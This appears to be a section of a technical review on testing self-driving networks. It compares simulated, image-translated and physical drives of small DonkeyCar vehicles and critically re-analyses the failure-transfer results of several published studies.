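Searches and proofs show how a network behaves on generated images, but checking whether a failure also happens in the real world requires driving the scenario with a physical car. The studies below, most of which used small indoor cars, come closest to comparing translated tests with physical driving. Each covers a different part of that comparison, but none translated a set of simulated failures and then physically drove the same scenarios.

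### A translator that measures the car's position

Stocco and colleagues compared a physical DonkeyCar on a small indoor track with a simulated copy. A simulator records exactly how far the car is from the lane centre, but the physical car recorded only images, steering and throttle. The team therefore trained a network on images generated by CycleGAN to estimate the distance from a camera frame.

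1. They trained CycleGAN on 5,361 simulated and 6,639 real images.
2. The simulated car drove five laps, each at a fixed position: in the centre, on either border, or halfway between the centre and a border.
3. CycleGAN redrew the 5,362 frames from these laps in the style of the real camera. Each frame kept the distance that the simulator had recorded.
4. The distance network learned from the redrawn frames and these distances.
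5. During physical drives, it received ordinary camera frames and estimated where the car was.

The driving networks never received translated images, so a translation error could change the recorded result of a physical drive but not how the vehicle drove.

To check the distance network, the team placed the car by hand at the same five positions and recorded 6,638 frames while it stood still. The average error was 2.34 centimetres, or about 4% of the track's width. It ranged from 1.58 to 2.98 centimetres, depending on the position.

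That is accurate enough to follow the car around the track, but not to tell whether it is just inside or just outside the borders. A car was out of bounds when it was more than about 26 centimetres from the centre. The outermost test positions were only about 2.6 centimetres inside that limit, and the largest error, 2.98 centimetres, was at one of them. The network also had no training examples beyond the borders, so it may have underestimated larger distances. This may partly explain why the physical car briefly left the track and recovered in only 15 runs, compared with 45 in simulation. Runs in which the car left the track for good are easier to recognise without the network.

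### When a translator supplies the evidence for itself

A measurement that depends on a translator can't by itself show that the translator works. Suppose CycleGAN shifts the lane so that the car appears 5 centimetres too far right. After translation, a simulated frame from the lane centre shows the car 5 centimetres to the right, but its recorded distance is still zero, so the distance network learns to output zero for that picture. Its error on other translated frames is also close to zero, because they all have the same shift. But on a real frame from the lane centre, the network's output places the car 5 centimetres to the left. The team can detect this error only by testing on real frames with independently known positions.

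The hand-placed car in Stocco and colleagues' study provides such a test, although they don't raise the problem of circularity. They argue that if a network trained on CycleGAN's output is accurate on real frames, CycleGAN must have kept the features needed for the distance estimate. This is a good argument about the lane's position, but it doesn't cover a crack or reflection that affects steering without affecting the estimate.

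The test may also be less independent of CycleGAN's training than it seems. It used 6,638 real frames, and the training used 6,639. The paper describes the test frames as additional data, but the nearly equal totals suggest the two sets may largely overlap. CycleGAN trained without the correct distances, so an overlap would not have revealed them, but it would have made the translated images match the test's lighting and viewpoints unusually well. The car was also stationary, so the images had no motion blur, and the test included no positions between the five used in training.

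These limits affect one of the study's main findings, that the physical car took a different and less smooth path than the simulated one. Stocco and colleagues suggest noisier images and mechanical delays as causes. But the simulated positions were exact, while the physical ones were estimated separately for each frame, and random errors of a couple of centimetres would make even a smooth drive look jagged.

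### How many failures carried over

The team then altered the camera images during driving in both the simulator and the physical car. They used 19 corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each. Each of three network designs drove one lap under every condition, which gave 285 pairs of runs.

The paper reports that nearly 60% of results carried over. A result counts as carried over only if both tests in a pair received the same severity score, which depends on whether the car recovered and which fifth of the track it left. The published counts also allow a simpler comparison of passes and failures.

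| 285 pairs of runs | Fails physically | Passes physically |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 181 | 18 |
| Passes in simulation | 25 | 61 |

Two of the paper's tables disagree on the number of simulated passes (86 or 88); the calculations here use 86. About 91% of the simulated failures also occurred physically. That is better than chance, but most runs failed in both settings, so about 144 failures would have coincided even if the results were unrelated. Of the 86 simulated passes, 25 (29%) failed physically, so false confidence was a larger problem than false alarms.

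The severity scores matched in 165 pairs. In 61 of these, both tests passed. In the other 104, both tests had the same kind of failure in the same part of the track. About half of the 199 simulated failures therefore meet a standard close to the same-manner grade of failure preservation, while 91% meet the same-outcome grade.

The comparison can't establish the same-cause grade, partly because the simulated and physical cars used different networks. The team trained each design once on simulated images and once on real ones, so each of the six networks drove on the kind of images it had learned from. Translation is meant for networks that were trained on real images but have to drive on rendered ones, and the study gives little evidence about how many false alarms arise in that case.

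The difference between the settings depended on the type of corruption.

| Corruption | Runs in each setting | Simulated failures | Physical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Compression, pixelation and distortion | 45 | 15 | 10 |

Changes to brightness, contrast and saturation had the largest gap, with 27 failures in simulation and 38 in physical driving. Translators change these properties too, so when a translated test passes, it would make sense to repeat it with slightly lighter and darker frames. With one lap per condition, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

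Adversarial patterns, faint patterns that the team computed to push the steering left or right, gave the opposite result. In 36 pairs of runs, the simulated car failed 32 times and the physical car 22 times, and every physical failure also occurred in simulation. Eight of the ten failures that occurred only in simulation came from one network, Chauffeur, which completed every physical lap. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural variation in real images weakens the patterns. If so, a failure caused by the faint signals that CycleGAN can hide in its output would also be less likely to recur on a physical car.

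Physical drives are slow, so the team tested whether the network's uncertainty during each simulated run could help choose which passes to check physically. Driving only the 42 runs with higher uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures and saved about 13 hours. Driving 42 runs chosen at random would have found about 12 of the failures. Testers could use the same method for passes in translated tests, although nobody has shown that it works as well there.

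Translation can also help compare single-image tests with closed-loop ones. A recorded real frame often has no matching simulated frame with a known steering angle. Stocco and colleagues propose translating each real frame into the simulator's style, finding the simulated frame that looks most like the result, and using that simulated frame's angle. Translation errors can make this angle wrong. For example, if the translator straightens a bend, the frame will match a straight road and receive the angle for that road.

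The same three authors published a replication study of single-image and closed-loop testing in 2023. Lambertenghi and colleagues list it among studies that use generative models to make simulated images more realistic. They also cite it as evidence that single-image tests often miss critical failures of the whole system, a limitation that realistic translation doesn't remove.

### Two simulators and a digital twin

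In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict failures in a third simulator, a digital twin (software copy) of the DonkeyCar. They call the first two simulators digital siblings. The digital twin stands in for the physical car, so this comparison includes no physical drives.

In *Mind the Gap!*, the digital twin's steering matched the physical car's, but its position on the track did not, and that position determines whether a run is out of bounds.

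The team trained one CycleGAN for each of the three simulators, with 5,000 simulated images and 5,000 from the physical car's track. They saved each CycleGAN every five passes through the data and kept the version whose pictures looked best. One set of driving networks learned from plain simulator frames and drove on them. A second set learned from translated frames, and the CycleGANs translated every frame while they drove. Unlike in *Mind the Gap!*, each network learned from all the simulators together, so it used the same weights in each.

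A search generated difficult roads in each simulator, and the team ran every road in the other simulator too. They grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends, then multiplied the two failure rates for each group. If 80% of a group's roads fail in BeamNG and 50% fail in Udacity, the combined score is 0.4. If none fail in Udacity, the score is zero, however many fail in BeamNG. This rule suits a team that can run only a few physical tests and wants to avoid false alarms, but it discards any real weakness that appears in only one simulator.

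Biagiola and colleagues found that the two simulators together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives three correlations with the twin for each network. The pair's correlation should be the highest of the three, since the pair was the best predictor.

| Network | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
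| DAVE-2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Chauffeur | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Epoch | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Each network's highest correlation corresponds to 88% of the variance for Chauffeur, 43% for DAVE-2 and 35% for Epoch. Agreement between two simulators is therefore a much better guide for some networks than for others. The predictions are for groups of similar roads, so a high correlation doesn't show that a particular road fails in both places.

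The table gives only one set of figures per network, so it can't show whether translation improved the predictions. Agreement between translated simulators may also be misleading. All three CycleGANs learned to imitate images from the same indoor track, so their output should look more alike than the original frames do. The simulators might then agree more often just because their images share a visual style and its artifacts. Untranslated frames from BeamNG and Udacity are more independent in this respect.

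### Separating the images from the vehicle

In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a small DonkeyCar-based vehicle in four ways, which let them separate the effect of the images from the effect of the vehicle's movement.

| Test | Sensor data | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Physical |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated obstacles added | Physical |
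| Real world | Real | Physical |

Motion-capture cameras tracked the physical vehicle to within a millimetre, so these measurements did not depend on a translator. The team tested a DAVE-2 network trained on real images from one room and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. The table shows how many runs failed. Both systems passed every run on an easier course in the first room, and the modular system also passed every run in the unfamiliar room.

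| System and course | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On the hard course, DAVE-2's simulated failures were false alarms caused by the simulated images. All five failures remained when a physical vehicle replaced the simulated one, but they disappeared in mixed reality, which used mostly real images. The distance between the test path and the real-world path was 3.25 metres with software only, 3.55 metres with simulated images on the physical vehicle, and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

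In the unfamiliar room, the simulator gave false confidence instead. Lambertenghi and colleagues think its unchanging scenery left out the differences that caused the network's errors in the real room. A translator trained only on images from the first room would probably not expose this failure, because it would redraw the scene in the style the network was trained on. The translator would also need training images from the room where the car will drive.

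One experiment with the modular system allows a rough estimate of how much perception and actuation each contributed to the gap. When the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the physical vehicle, and the difference between the paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. If the remaining difference came entirely from the vehicle's movement, actuation accounted for about 18% of the original gap and perception for 82%. The study doesn't give these percentages itself. They apply to only one course, and the perception errors came from a depth sensor, not a camera.

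The simulated vehicle was still far from accurate. At the same steering commands, its left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the physical car's, and its right turns were 14% tighter. When both cars followed set waypoints without using a camera, their paths differed by 0.07 metres on a straight line and 0.38 metres in a sharp turn. These differences are smaller than the turning error would suggest because a controller that tracks the car's position can correct for turning too tightly, though it has less room to do so near the steering limit. Image translation does not correct the turning error, so the simulated car could still easily pass a bend that the physical car takes too wide.

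Mixed reality's close match with real driving is expected, because it uses the physical car's own camera images and adds only the obstacles. The match indicates what nearly perfect images could achieve with a physical vehicle. The study did not test realistic images with a simulated vehicle, the combination that sim-to-real translation provides.

These courses would make a useful test for a translator. A good translator should remove DAVE-2's five false alarms on the hard course and reveal its failures in the unfamiliar room. One that just made every image easier would remove the false alarms but miss the failures. The test would need more runs, though. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and on the real hard course, all four failures in the 16 runs would still occur on the real course about 4% of the time.

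Stocco reports that his group has begun altering sensor data on a full-size Volkswagen Passat and recording failures such as oversteer, collisions and road departures. Because these tests alter data from real sensors, they can show how the car reacts to disturbed images, but not whether a failure on a translated simulator frame is genuine.

### What the wider research compares with reality

For their 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research on the gap between simulated and real driving tests. They found 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies, of which 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap. Of these, 41 generated or modified sensor data or scene content, including 14 that used diffusion models and 12 that used adversarial networks. Some of the diffusion studies generated traffic or vehicle paths rather than translating camera images, and one of the adversarial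 networks translated laser-scanner data.

The main results classify techniques and real-world references separately, so they don't show how many translation studies had a physical reference. The hardware listed for individual studies gives some idea. Neither Amini and Nejati nor Lambertenghi and Stocco, in their study of quality scores, used physical test equipment. Baresi and colleagues are listed as using only computing hardware, and Pahk and colleagues as using a camera and positioning equipment. Among these image-translation studies, only *Mind the Gap!* is listed as using a vehicle, and it used the translated images to train the distance network. Of the 56 studies of camera perception, 30 reported no hardware.

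A study can also use a real reference, such as a set of recorded images, without a physical drive. Of the 61 studies that used at least two of the mapping's four kinds of measure, only nine used three or more, including three that used all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend pairing simulated and physical runs, reporting every combination of pass and failure, and keeping cases near the pass threshold separate. Their search excluded work without verifiable peer review, so it leaves out many company reports.

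Practitioners describe a similar problem. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test autonomous vehicles at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees said that how realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose, and that one good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. They considered perception particularly hard to test because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are difficult to reproduce. One chief engineer said that even assessing the realism of images and point clouds is hard, and no participant described an established way to decide when scenarios are realistic enough. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, so these views may not be typical of the industry.

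The interviews also point to two difficulties that better images would not solve. A network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer, so the network on the road may differ slightly from the one that failed in the simulator. Some critical failures also occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, so one safe physical drive is weak evidence that a simulated failure was a false alarm. If a scenario fails on 20% of drives, five drives will all pass about a third of the time, and it takes 14 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.
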